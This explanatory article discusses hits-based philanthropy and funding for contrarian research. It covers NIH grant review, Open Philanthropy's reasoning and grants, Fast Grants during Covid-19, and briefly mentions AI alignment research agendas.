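# Hits-based philanthropy and the funding of contrarian research, including in AI safety

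## How research is funded and what a bet on an unpopular idea is

Hits-based philanthropy is giving in which the funder accepts that most grants will achieve little, because it expects a few very large successes to supply most of the good. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, popularized the term. It took the idea from venture capital, where investors back many young companies and earn most of their profit from a handful. In science, this often means funding contrarian research, whose premise most specialists in the field doubt.

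Such research needs special backers because of how scientists ordinarily get their money. Few can pay for their own experiments, so they apply for grants. In the United States, they apply mainly to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research. NIH supplied about 56% of federal research money at American universities in fiscal year 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026).

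### One proposal at the National Institutes of Health

Suppose a biologist wants to test whether a common bacterium causes a disease that textbooks attribute to diet. She applies for an R01, the standard NIH grant for scientists who run their own laboratories and choose their own questions. NIH sends the application to a study section, a standing panel of outside scientists in one field, and to the institute that would fund the work. The University of Oregon (2020) told its applicants to expect the panel to meet four to five months after the deadline.

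At least three panel members read the application closely, write critiques and give it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. They consider the importance of the question, the rigor and feasibility of the plan, and the team's expertise and resources. According to NIAID's *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, reviewers may weigh these as they see fit, so a very important project can score well despite other weaknesses.

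The panel then meets to discuss some of the applications. It used to discuss roughly the better half, but NIH cut that share to 30–35% to clear a backlog after the government shutdown of late 2025. *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extended the cut, by which time NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round. The panel now does not discuss applications in the middle third, but NIH still considers them for funding.

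After the discussion, every panel member votes in private. NIH averages the votes, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten, so a mean of 1.34 becomes a score of 13. This averaging can hurt an unpopular idea. If ten of twenty panel members think the bacterium proposal is brilliant and give it a 1, while the other ten think it misguided and give it a 6, it scores 35. A competing proposal that all twenty members think is good and give a 3 scores 30 and ranks ahead. A funder that counted only the most enthusiastic votes would rank the bacterium proposal first. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) likewise argue in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* that averaging favors consensus more than rules that drop the worst marks or look for a few strong champions.

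R01 applications also receive a percentile, which the University of Arizona defines as the approximate share of applications that the same study section scored better over the past year. At the 7th percentile, about 7% did better. The institute's advisory council, made up of scientists and members of the public, then reviews the application. Staff draft a funding plan, and the institute's director makes the final decision.

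For years about half of the institutes simplified that last step with a payline, a percentile cutoff. They generally funded applications that scored within it, with exceptions on either side. NIH (2025) ended the practice from the January 2026 council round, and institutes must now consider the scores alongside their priorities, budgets and the spread of their existing grants. The effect varies by institute. In *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026), the acting head of the mental health institute expected no large changes because her staff had always looked beyond the score, while the neurology institute was giving up a payline it had used.

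NIH may go further. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), issued in August, proposed withholding the final score from everyone, including program staff, and reporting only whether an application fell in the top quarter, the second quarter or the undiscussed half. NIH argued that scores are imprecise estimates and that staff rely on them too heavily. The change would give officials more room to back a proposal that divided its panel, but also to pass over any proposal for reasons unrelated to its science.

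That worry has some basis. Jennifer Troyer, who oversaw grants at the NIH genome institute until the end of 2025, told NPR (*These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped*, 2026) that awards she had signed were stopped after the health department, the White House budget office or the White House itself flagged them.

Most applications to NIH fail, whether or not the idea is popular. NIH funded 8,161 of the 62,592 applications for research project grants it received in fiscal 2025, a success rate of 13.0%, down from 18.5% the year before (*Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers*, 2026). DrugMonkey, a pseudonymous blog by a researcher who has sat on NIH review panels, reports that NIH funded virtually every application ranked at the 4th percentile or better, compared with roughly the 9th in earlier years (*NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, 2026). Joshua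 Jacobs, a biomedical engineer at Columbia University who had a proposal at the 7th percentile, told The Transmitter that he did not know whether to close down existing projects (*NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025*). When the cutoff is this strict, one skeptical reviewer can keep an application from being funded.

If the biologist wins a grant, NIH approves a project of four or five years. Until recently, it paid for one year at a time and nearly always funded the project to the end if she made satisfactory progress. Since 2025 it has paid more grants in full at the start. This leaves money for fewer awards that year, which, as the Congressional Research Service notes, helps explain the lower success rate.

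When the grant ends, she can apply to renew it, but she must compete before a study section again. In *Apply for a Renewal*, NIAID advises applicants to publish first, because reviewers judge the quantity and quality of their papers. It advises those who missed several aims or lack good data to submit a new proposal instead. Reviewers do forgive a change of plan that led to meaningful results. But if the bacterium turns out to be harmless and journals aren't interested, our biologist will have little to show at renewal, however sensible the experiment was. Azoulay and Greenblatt used renewal decisions to measure whether NIH review works against risk-takers.

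### Foundations and venture firms

A private foundation can skip most of this. A review panel is optional, and the key figure is usually a program officer, an employee who knows a field, looks for people to fund and argues for them inside the organization. The officer may not make the final decision. At the MacArthur Foundation, the program officer writes an analysis of the proposal for the leadership, and some grants also need the board's approval. *Grantmaking Decisions* reports that boards elsewhere let staff choose and sign off as a formality.

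Open Philanthropy let each officer decide alone on a small part of their grantmaking. Its "50/40/10 rule", described in a 2017 update to Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, required senior staff to understand and support the case for at least half of each officer's grantmaking. For at least 90%, including that half, the organization's leaders had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. Officers could give the remaining 10% or less on their own judgment, after basic checks that the grants would not endanger the organization. Open Philanthropy told applicants that the officer usually wrote up the case for a grant and settled it with senior leadership, often within one to two weeks.

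The rule is based on who knows most about each project. *Projects, People and Processes*, by the organization's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, describes ways for a few donors to give away large sums they have no time to examine. The donors can judge each project themselves from a staff member's pitch, but they then know less than the staff member, who knows less than the applicant. Or they can choose staff carefully and rely on their judgment, which leaves the decision to someone who knows more about the project but makes it harder for anyone else to check.

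A venture capital firm also differs from a foundation in how it learns whether it was right. The firm raises a fund from investors, and its partners buy shares in young companies. They commonly invest in rounds, adding money only if the company has grown or proved something since the last one, which is called staged funding. Most of the companies may fail, but one huge success can repay the entire fund. Within a decade or so, the partners know how much money their bets made or lost. A foundation owns no part of a discovery it pays for. The benefit goes to patients, companies and other scientists over decades, and nobody reports it to the foundation, which has to estimate it in advance.

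### The terms of a bet

That estimate is usually an expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A $1 million grant with a one-in-twenty chance of a result worth $100 million, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of $5 million. By this measure it is better than a safe project that costs the same and is certain to yield $2 million, even though the grant has a 95% chance of producing nothing of value.

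Making many such grants reduces this risk, but a funder who makes twenty still has a 36% chance that all of them fail (0.95^20), and one who makes fifty has about an 8% chance. These figures assume that the projects succeed or fail independently, and fifty grants that all rest on one doubtful theory are closer to a single bet. The expected value also depends on the estimated chance of success, and few people can tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance by reading a proposal. If the true chance is 1%, the same grant has an expected value of $1 million and merely breaks even.

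Neglectedness is how little money and effort a problem or idea receives from others. A parasite that two laboratories study is more neglected than a cancer that two thousand study. Funders look for neglected problems because the first researchers to work on one can often get results that later researchers cannot. A grant's counterfactual impact is what would not have happened without it. If another foundation would have paid for the same experiment a month later, the grant's counterfactual impact is that the experiment happened a month sooner.

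Novelty is distance from existing work, while risk, as Azoulay and Greenblatt use the word, is uncertainty about whether a project can succeed. A project can be high in one and low in the other, though the two often go together and people treat them as one thing. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in 1984 that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, the idea was highly novel, since doctors blamed stress and acid, but testing it was fairly direct. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. Making human insulin in the late 1970s was less novel but still risky. Other scientists had already shown how to splice genes, so the principle was not much in doubt, but the teams could still have trouble carrying out the work or lose the race to a rival.

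Risk does not guarantee a large reward. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that the Human Genome Project had both a high chance of success and a high expected payoff when it began. They assume that, on the whole, riskier science matters more when it works, but acknowledge that there is little evidence for this.

### Why an idea is unpopular

An unpopular idea may be wrong. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result, and most physicists dropped the subject.

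An unpopular idea may be sound but ahead of the tools or knowledge that others would need to build on it. The surgeon Judah Folkman argued that angiogenesis, the growth of new blood vessels, plays a part in cancer. For more than a decade, few scientists pursued the work because they considered his findings uncertain and hard to follow up.

An idea may also be good and feasible but bring no reward to the people who work on it. Universities hire and promote for originality, so a researcher who spends five years building a dataset for everyone else, or repeating other people's experiments, may damage their career even though the work carries almost no technical risk.

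An idea may be unpopular because it is wrong, because the tools it needs don't exist yet, or only because nobody funds it. These cases look much the same to a funder, since each has few papers, few senior supporters and some skeptical reviews. A wrong idea should get no money. An early one may need just enough to keep a few people working on it until the tools exist, and a large grant made too soon achieves little. Where lack of funding is the only obstacle, a grant can remove it at once. Neglectedness is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean that others overlooked an opportunity or that they considered it and sensibly declined.

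Famous cases in which a doubted idea proved right are little help in estimating how often such ideas succeed. People still tell the story of Barry Marshall, who argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, because he was right, and nobody keeps a comparable list of doubted ideas that were wrong.

### Alignment research and neural networks

Artificial intelligence research includes both a past example of such a bet and a current one. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, each of which adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the examples or goals it is trained on. Today's leading AI systems are very large networks of this kind, though for long periods most AI researchers expected little of the approach.

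AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, including when the systems are very capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute adds that such systems should avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. It warns that methods that work on present models may not work on stronger ones. A research agenda in alignment is a line of work with its own central question, methods and view of what counts as progress.

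Research agendas in AI alignment can disagree even about the source of the problem. The AI Security Institute's program chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of them. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around an AI system. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the training process itself more predictable. A minority agenda is one that few people in the field work on and most think unlikely to succeed. Its funder has to decide before the field knows whether it will work, because part of the evidence would have to come from systems that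 nobody has built yet.

People who want more money to reach unpopular ideas disagree about how to achieve this. Advocates of hits-based giving would let well-informed individuals make large bets without waiting for others to agree. The people behind Fast Grants, a program that began during the Covid-19 pandemic, favor speed and trust researchers' judgment about their own work. Others support focused research organizations, which are time-limited nonprofit teams that run like start-ups and build one tool, dataset or method for public use. Defenders of evidence, expert review and public accountability doubt that a funder's confidence justifies bypassing any of them.

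Much of the disagreement is about facts: how unequal the returns to research are, whether reviewers score risky work lower than it deserves, what government programs for high-risk projects have achieved, and whether anyone can tell that a neglected idea is promising before the results are in.

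## The case for hits-based giving

Karnofsky's *Hits-based giving* set out Open Philanthropy's reasons for this kind of giving in April 2016. Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for charities with strong evidence that they save or improve lives at low cost. Open Philanthropy's main job was to help Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, give away their fortune. GiveWell's readers expected to see the evidence behind every recommendation, and much of the essay explains why the new organization would often make grants without it.

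### The argument for long odds

Holden Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so he counts them as equally promising. On this view, a funder has no reason to like or dislike risk for its own sake. Open Philanthropy would make either kind of grant, including for work more than 90% likely to fail, if the expected value was high enough.

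The example doesn't show which kind of grant is usually better, and Karnofsky admits that precise estimates are often impossible. He expects long shots to be the better choice fairly often because of the history of philanthropy, the freedom philanthropists have, and the example of investors.

Karnofsky chose his historical cases for the size of their effects and takes no position on whether each effect was good. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farming in poor countries that many people see as the start of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops that they credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a wealthy feminist advised by the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger, was by one historian's account the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. The political scientist Steven Teles argues that conservative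 donors changed the American legal profession by spending heavily on distant goals with no way of predicting success.

A rough calculation shows why such cases impress Karnofsky. Alexander Berger, now the organization's chief executive, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2025 that well-studied health programs can save a life for around $5,000. If the Rockefeller money deserves credit for even 1% of the billion lives, saving as many through those programs would have cost $50 billion. That sum would pay for many failed grants. But the three cases are famous successes, so they cannot show how many grants failed, and Karnofsky claims only that there are "at least a few" such cases.

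His next reason is that philanthropists can do things other institutions can't. Governments and investors have more money, but governments have to justify themselves to a wide public and investors have to make a profit. A philanthropist can pay for an idea that is too early for anyone else, that may take decades, or that only someone with deep knowledge would see as important. Tuna still makes this argument. She told Stanford PACS, the university's center on philanthropy and civil society, that the freedom to take risks is one of philanthropy's most underused advantages.

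In a talk whose transcript GiveWell (2017) published, Karnofsky said a funder might make ten bets and be content if nine had no impact, as long as the tenth made up for them all. He thinks long shots suit philanthropists even better than they suit investors, because philanthropists do not need their money back. But philanthropists also lack the feedback investors get, and a foundation that chooses badly can carry on for decades without finding out.

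### Rules that would screen out the best grants

Karnofsky then tests several rules of ordinary good judgment by asking whether the best imaginable grant would have passed each one. He thinks a rule that would have excluded the research behind the Green Revolution is wrong for this kind of giving, however well it works elsewhere.

The demand for strong evidence fails this test. Gathering good evidence takes sustained and expensive effort, so an idea backed by it has usually had plenty of money already, and another funder adds little. Some work, such as scientific research or attempts to change policy, is also hard to test in advance. He also drops the demand for a high probability of success, because a funder usually needs strong evidence to justify assigning one.

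He wants staff to know what experts think without deferring to them, because a grant that lays the groundwork for changing expert opinion is a strong candidate for a hit. But he takes it as a bad sign if nobody with long experience of an issue agrees with the funder. Where experts disagree, the funder has to be willing to side with some of them, and he believes a funder can often learn enough to judge whose arguments are better. That assumes a lot, since the experts the funder sides against also know the subject.

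He sees the appeal of two arguments for avoiding controversy. People should be less sure of themselves when intelligent, well-meaning people disagree with them, and two groups that spend money opposing each other might do more good by giving it all to the poor. He treats these as reasons to prefer GiveWell's charities but sets them aside when looking for hits. He argues that many hits come from changing social norms or the minds of people in power. The pill was highly controversial, which he thinks is why government and other funders neglected research on it.

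Open Philanthropy also gave up on justifying every grant fully in writing. Karnofsky feared that staff who had to defend each grant in public would drift toward grants that were easy to defend. His example is macroeconomic stabilization policy, or how governments and central banks respond to recessions. Staff had formed their views over years of reading and conversation, and he thought others neglected the subject partly because it was hard to summarize. So staff argued for a grant in an internal document, and after decision-makers approved the basic idea, other employees adapted the document for publication.

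Karnofsky's most contentious exception concerns conflicts of interest and intellectual bubbles, groups of like-minded people who reinforce each other's views. Program officers were often friends with the people best suited to advise them or receive grants. Karnofsky shared a house with friends from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. If he had asked friends not to advise him or seek grants, he would have lost some of the opinions he valued most. Because a few projects might account for most of the good, he thought that losing even one idea could greatly reduce the total.

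As safeguards, he proposed that staff tell decision-makers about their connections, look for the best counterarguments, learn the important issues themselves, and consult colleagues who had no ties to the people involved. He accepted that some grants would still have strong support from friends and little from anyone else. His argument accounts for the good ideas that a strict rule would exclude but includes no estimate of the weak ones that friendship lets through. Weak ideas matter because a hits-based funder relies on its own guesses about probability, and friends who agree with each other can push those guesses up.

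### How to choose without the usual rules

Karnofsky says he doesn't know enough about the funders behind past hits to be confident about what they did right, so he offers working principles. He starts from three questions Open Philanthropy already asked of any cause: how important, neglected, and tractable it is. A cause is tractable if a funder has a clear way to make progress on it.

Since nobody can assign a probability to every outcome of a project, he suggests looking at the best and worst plausible cases. The good the project would do if it met all its long-term goals is a rough measure of its importance. The more harm it could do if it were misguided, the more cautious the funder should be and the harder they should look for counterarguments.

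Deep knowledge matters because a funder who knows a field only slightly can go wrong in two ways. If it backs exciting projects that other funders also like, its money adds little, and if it backs exciting projects that nobody else will fund, it tends to end up with the ones that better-informed funders rejected for good reasons. He argues that the only way to avoid both problems is to know more than those funders, either by doing a great deal of work or by trusting someone who has. He also advises learning what other funders want and hesitating over any project that seems a natural fit for one of them.

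Karnofsky wants few people to make each decision. He thinks a compromise between many people with different views will probably be reasonable, but doubts it will often be extraordinary. In 2016 he and Tuna still approved every grant, and his long-term aim was to let the best-informed person set the strategy for each cause. The same thinking led him to prefer strong leaders to attractive plans. He would rather give a capable person money with few or no conditions than pay unremarkable people to carry out the funder's plan.

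The grant he describes as ideal combines these principles. A trusted staff member who knows a field well is very excited about someone with an unusual approach that few others appreciate. The idea sounds strange to Karnofsky at first, but when he asks how it could go wrong, he finds that the staff member has already thought carefully about his questions.

### Confidence and arrogance

He expects many such grants to make the funder look overconfident and underinformed to outsiders, and he concedes that the outsiders will sometimes be right. He uses "arrogance" to mean holding strong views without enough investigation, and argues that a funder can put a lot of money behind a controversial idea without being arrogant.

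Unlike an arrogant funder, which is sure it is right and jumps to conclusions, a good hits-based funder says openly how much it doubts its own projects and works hard to understand the case against its ideas as well as the case for them. Karnofsky thinks arrogance does the most harm when people believe that the end justifies the means, so he also rules out deception, coercion and other breaches of everyday ethics.

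He says these differences can be observed, but some are easier to observe than others. Anyone can see whether a funder admits doubt, and lies often come out. It is much harder to judge from outside whether its staff understand a field, and most of his argument depends on this. His answer is to publish the main arguments on each side of a decision, the premises that matter most, how the staff reached it, and what a reader could do to form a confident view. He admits this will often fail to persuade. He says it suits very rich donors who can spend time on the questions, while people giving smaller sums would largely have to take Open Philanthropy on trust.

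### A second look at rejected proposals

In October 2016, six months after the essay, Open Philanthropy applied its approach to scientists whom the NIH had turned down. Since 2009 the NIH has run the Transformative Research Award, a competition for unconventional, high-risk projects that might overturn accepted ideas. The competition received roughly 150 to 300 proposals a year and funded 8 to 12. Open Philanthropy asked the 2016 competition's unsuccessful applicants to send it the same proposals, along with the NIH reviewers' comments. It hoped to find good projects and to test its belief that funders neglect high-risk research. More than half of the year's original applicants responded, and *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP* reports 120 applications.

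The review team read all the abstracts and, after about nine hours of discussion, kept 73 proposals. One or two reviewers then examined each proposal, usually for three to four hours, and another 18 hours of discussion reduced the list to about 20. The team sought outside reviews of some, made rough estimates of their impact and questioned some applicants. Almost a year after the launch, it had approved four grants worth $10,800,544. Youngs (2017) explained the bet behind each one in *Our 'Second Chance' Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants*.

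| Project | Grant | What could go wrong | What success could bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine to prevent cancer, tested in pet dogs (Arizona State University) | $6.4 million | The idea is new, and such trials are rare and hard to run | Evidence for a similar vaccine in people |
| Reading the sequence of single protein molecules (University of Notre Dame) | $2.1 million | Reliable measurement at that scale is very difficult | Faster, cheaper protein analysis and detection of germs |
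| How viruses imitate histones, the proteins that package DNA (Rockefeller University) | $1.5 million | The mechanism may not occur in other viruses | New targets for antiviral drugs |
| Repairing damaged livers with stem cells (University of California, San Francisco) | $825,000 | The method relies on new techniques for removing damaged cells | Treatment for a disease that kills about 2 million people a year |

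Open Philanthropy's judgments bore little relation to those of the NIH reviewers, even though its staff could read the NIH comments. Of the proposals that survived Open Philanthropy's first cut, 44% had reached the second phase of the NIH review, compared with 40% of its final 15. Youngs reports a similar pattern among the proposals it dropped. She suggests that the judgments differed because Open Philanthropy cared most about benefit to humanity, while the NIH wanted projects that would overturn paradigms.

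The team and the NIH agreed more about the winners. Without knowing which proposals the NIH had funded, the team gave those 12 an average rating of 3.6 out of 5, and all of them would have passed its first cut.

The staff were also surprised by how conventional many of the proposals were. They guessed that applicants tone down their ideas to get past review panels. If so, the boldest projects never reached Open Philanthropy because scientists had not written them up for the NIH.

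The exercise only partly supported the belief it was meant to test. Staff found four projects worth almost $11 million that the NIH had passed over, and Youngs was confident that they had rejected other deserving ones, though staff disagreed about which. But they turned down 116 proposals from a pool that should have been full of neglected bets. The low agreement between the two sets of reviewers can't show which chose better, because that depends on what the projects went on to achieve.

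The largest of the four had produced no clear answer by mid-2024. Its trial gave more than 800 healthy dogs either the vaccine or a placebo and followed them for five years. Youngs had warned at the start that even a trial this size was somewhat too small to detect the likely effects, so Open Philanthropy considered it mainly exploratory. After the trial ended in May 2024, Calviri (2024), the company run by the vaccine's inventor, Stephen Albert Johnston, announced that the vaccine had caused no significant harm and that the first results were encouraging. The company was still analyzing whether vaccinated dogs got less cancer. Johnston had also said that they seemed to die less often of heart disease and dementia, according to dvm360's *Calviri has gathered results from its 5-year study*. His company hopes to sell the vaccine, so a claim this broad needs published data to support it.

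### David Baker and Neil King

A grant from the same period is a stronger candidate for a hit. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. David Baker's lab at the University of Washington had built Rosetta, a program that predicts how a chain will fold and helps scientists design proteins that don't exist in nature. His colleague Neil King wanted to use such designs to make a flu vaccine that would work against many strains.

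*How Neil King and David Baker are using AI* (Budiman, 2024) describes how the two researchers came to be funded by Open Philanthropy. King had spent more than a year sending proposals to the NIH and other government funders without success. Baker had money from the Gates Foundation for vaccine work but could not find large-scale support for improving Rosetta. Two Open Philanthropy program officers heard about the project at a small meeting on flu vaccines. Open Philanthropy recommended $11,367,500 over five years, which the Institute for Protein Design, where both men work, divided almost equally between Rosetta and the vaccine. Good Ventures' *University of Washington — Protein Design Research (David Baker)* dates that support to November 2017 and lists a second grant of $3,263,750 four years later.

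The first grant helped Baker's laboratory add deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to its methods. King's vaccine displays pieces of the flu virus in a regular pattern on a tiny engineered particle, so that the immune system recognizes them more easily. By October 2024 it was in its first trials in people, though it did not protect against every strain. His laboratory and another at the university had also used the particles to make a Covid-19 vaccine, which regulators in Britain and South Korea approved. Budiman reports that the Covid-19 vaccine produced about three times as many neutralizing antibodies, which block infection, as the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine. In September 2024 King won two federal grants totaling $70 million, and the next month Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

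Open Philanthropy can't claim the Nobel Prize as a result of its grant. The prize honored Baker for designing new proteins, and his group had made the first entirely new one in 2003, fourteen years before the grant. Baker also had Gates funding and a growing reputation, so he was less obscure than the ideal grantee in Karnofsky's essay. The case that the grant made a difference is stronger for King, who told Budiman that it was "literally life or death for our flu program". King was a grateful grantee speaking to his funder, but the government's refusals support his account. It is harder to say how much of the Covid-19 vaccine to credit to a grant for flu research, and Budiman offers no estimate.

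### Attempts to count the hits

One successful grant is weak evidence that the whole strategy works. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (December 2016) proposed to find out whether it does. He was sympathetic to the approach but worried that a funder who chose poorly would in effect be giving at random. Such a funder would do about as well as the average project, which might be worse than the best charities GiveWell had already found. He suspected that stories of successful investors might reflect survivorship bias, since people mostly hear from the winners, and he thought incentives were worse in the nonprofit world.

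His simplest test was to take the ten largest foundations between 1975 and 2000, estimate the good done by their biggest hits, and divide it by their total spending. If the result was about the same as for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, he would be largely convinced. He offered $1,500 for an answer and later raised the offer to $2,000.

By March 2017 he and a colleague had worked out a fuller plan for a volunteer to compare five large aid funders that took big risks with five that relied on proven methods. The volunteer would pick four of each funder's ten largest grants, two that looked especially successful and two that looked average, and the organizers would rank all 40 without knowing who had funded them. The plan could easily miss rare hits, a problem any such study would struggle with. If one grant in fifty is a hit, a random sample of 20 from the risk-takers would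 contain none about two times in three. Choosing the likeliest successes helps, but looking only at the largest grants would miss any hit that began as a small one.

The study never got that far. In August 2017 Wildeford reported that most large foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and that existing records usually began after 2000. He had already named one possible hit at Open Philanthropy, its campaigns to persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. It had granted $7.2 million to these campaigns, about an eighth of its giving outside GiveWell's top charities. He thought they might be better value than the best of those charities if the companies kept their promises.

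After Open Philanthropy had given away more than $4 billion, Berger published an essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that is the nearest thing to a retrospective from inside the organization. He had once expected the best grants to be either safe and well studied or very risky with an enormous payoff. He now thinks that medium-risk grants, including much policy advocacy and scientific research, can compete with both. One success he cites began in 2015, when Open Philanthropy started to support campaigners for more housing. A grant let Brian Hanlon, a Forest Service employee who volunteered for the cause, work on it full time. Hanlon later founded California YIMBY, which helped win a 2025 state law that allows apartment buildings near frequent public transport. Berger also counts the early grants in AI safety as a success.

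He mainly regrets moving too slowly, as with lead poisoning, where the organization missed several chances to fund work that already looked promising. He admits that its grants before Covid-19 did not prevent a poor global response to the pandemic. He mentions lessons from failed bets but doesn't name the bets or say how many there were, so readers can't compare the record with the 90% failure rate Karnofsky was prepared to accept.

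Coefficient Giving has kept most of the 2016 reasoning since Karnofsky left in 2024. In its current explanation of hits-based giving, it argues that an idea with strong evidence, expert agreement and obvious appeal probably has enough money already, and it still says that it can't be certain how to find hits. It now has far more to spend, and directed over $1 billion to grants in 2025. Much of the growth is going to safer work. In 2026 it committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, the largest single step in its expansion of global health giving. The commitment is consistent with Karnofsky's arithmetic, under which neither safe nor risky grants have an advantage.

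## The case for fast grants and trust in researchers

Open Philanthropy took almost a year to choose four grants from proposals the NIH had rejected. Fast Grants, which funded Covid-19 research, made its first awards within 48 hours in April 2020. Its founders also thought ordinary funders were missing good work, but their first complaint was that the money came too slowly.

Fast Grants began with a five-minute phone call between Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023). Leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could redirect their existing grants to the new virus. Collison and Cowen, with the bioengineer Patrick Hsu, opened the program about ten days after having the idea and ran it through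 the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where Cowen teaches.

### Decisions in 48 hours

Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* limited applications to people who ran their own research group at an academic institution, were already working on a project that could help within six months, and needed more money to finish it. The application form took less than half an hour to complete. The founders expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 in the first week.

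Twenty scientists, most of them early in their careers and from leading universities, reviewed the applications. At least three of them read each funded application, but they didn't have to agree. The founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding. Under that rule, the bacterium proposal that split its NIH panel in half could have won a grant.

In total, Fast Grants received more than 6,000 applications and made over 260 grants, worth more than $50 million. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000 and averaged about $190,000. About 4% of applications succeeded, a much lower share than at the NIH. The founders estimate that each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours, which works out to four to eight minutes of reviewing per application, compared with hours for each proposal on Open Philanthropy's shortlist.

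Winners could spend the money on any research related to Covid-19, but they had to send a one-paragraph update each month and post their papers publicly before journals accepted them. *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) describes one of the winners who waited longer than two days, Jonathan Maguire, a pediatrician in Toronto. His approval took ten days, and the money took four more. The program allowed itself 14 days to decide in its second call, in July 2020, because many of the obvious projects were under way and the remaining choices needed more thought.

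### What the recipients reported

The founders of Fast Grants surveyed their recipients and published the results in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), an essay on the venture capital firm a16z's website. Of those who replied, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months.

These figures probably overstate the program's effect. People who have just received money have reason to speak well of the donor, and the founders don't say how many people replied. The founders also doubt the 64% figure, since they think most of these scientists might have found the money eventually. They guess that the program brought some important work forward by about six months.

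A survey of Fast Grants winners can't show whether the 64% who said their work wouldn't have happened without the grant were right. The best evidence would come from applicants who narrowly missed a grant. If most of them did the same work anyway, the winners were probably wrong. If few did, the 64% figure is more believable.

On science funding in general, 57% of respondents said they spent over a quarter of their time on grant applications. If they could spend their existing funding however they liked, 78% said they would change their research program "a lot", 81% would make it more ambitious and 62% would work outside their usual field. The founders concluded that scientists are cautious because of the funding system, not by choice.

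The survey shows that these scientists want more freedom, but it doesn't show that they would use it well. Only 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely. Freedom might therefore lead to larger projects and more changes of field without producing nearly as much contrarian research.

### A saliva test and an antidepressant

One of Fast Grants' clearest successes was SalivaDirect, a Covid-19 test from Yale University. Early in the pandemic, testing required a trained clinician to push a swab deep into a patient's nose, and both swabs and clinicians were scarce. Yale researchers compared saliva with swabs from the same patients and found that saliva detected the virus more reliably. Their School of Public Health had not provided money in time, although Yale's endowment exceeded $30 billion. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration authorized the test for emergency use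 in August 2020, about four months after the program opened. An ordinary NIH application submitted that April would barely have reached a review panel by then.

The largest Fast Grant went to Edward Mills of McMaster University, who co-led the TOGETHER trial, which compared several Covid-19 treatments with a placebo. Quick funding helped the team start recruiting patients in Brazil. In October 2021 the researchers reported that fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant, cut hospital admissions among Covid-19 patients by up to 30%. Doctors in many countries began to prescribe it, and Ontario added it to its treatment guidelines. Mills told Borthwick that no traditional funder would have paid for the trial.

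Anyone judging Fast Grants at the end of 2021 would have counted fluvoxamine as a hit, but in May 2022 the FDA declined to authorize it for Covid-19, and later American trials found no clear benefit. The grant still paid for a large trial that tested 11 treatments in less than two years, which was useful whether or not any of them worked.

The founders also paid for drug trials in the United States, but few of these took place. They mainly blame university ethics committees, which were slow to approve trials even during the emergency. Fast funding saves little time if researchers then wait months for approval.

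Fast Grants had even less effect on vaccines. The *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2* describes an outside donor spending an hour reviewing the projects announced by then, about half of which concerned vaccine development. The founders accept that their program did not affect when vaccines arrived. They credit decades of slow basic research, some of it funded by the system they were criticizing. Three NIH grants at the University of Texas at Austin before 2020, for example, led to the stabilized spike protein used in the Moderna and BioNTech vaccines.

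### The cost of delay and paperwork

Speed matters in a pandemic because a test or drug that arrives months late does nothing for the people who fell ill in the meantime. The founders think delays do similar harm in ordinary research, though it is harder to see. IFP's *Funding Delays Are Slowing Scientific Progress* (2023) warned that NIH applicants might wait up to 20 months for the money.

Writing applications also takes time away from research. A Federation of American Scientists memo urging the NIH to copy Fast Grants cites surveys in which scientists spent 44% of their research time on administration, about half of it before they had won a grant. The 6,000 applications to Fast Grants took at most about half an hour each to write, on average. According to the memo, an application for an R01 grant from the NIH takes more than three months, though researchers don't spend all of that time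 writing.

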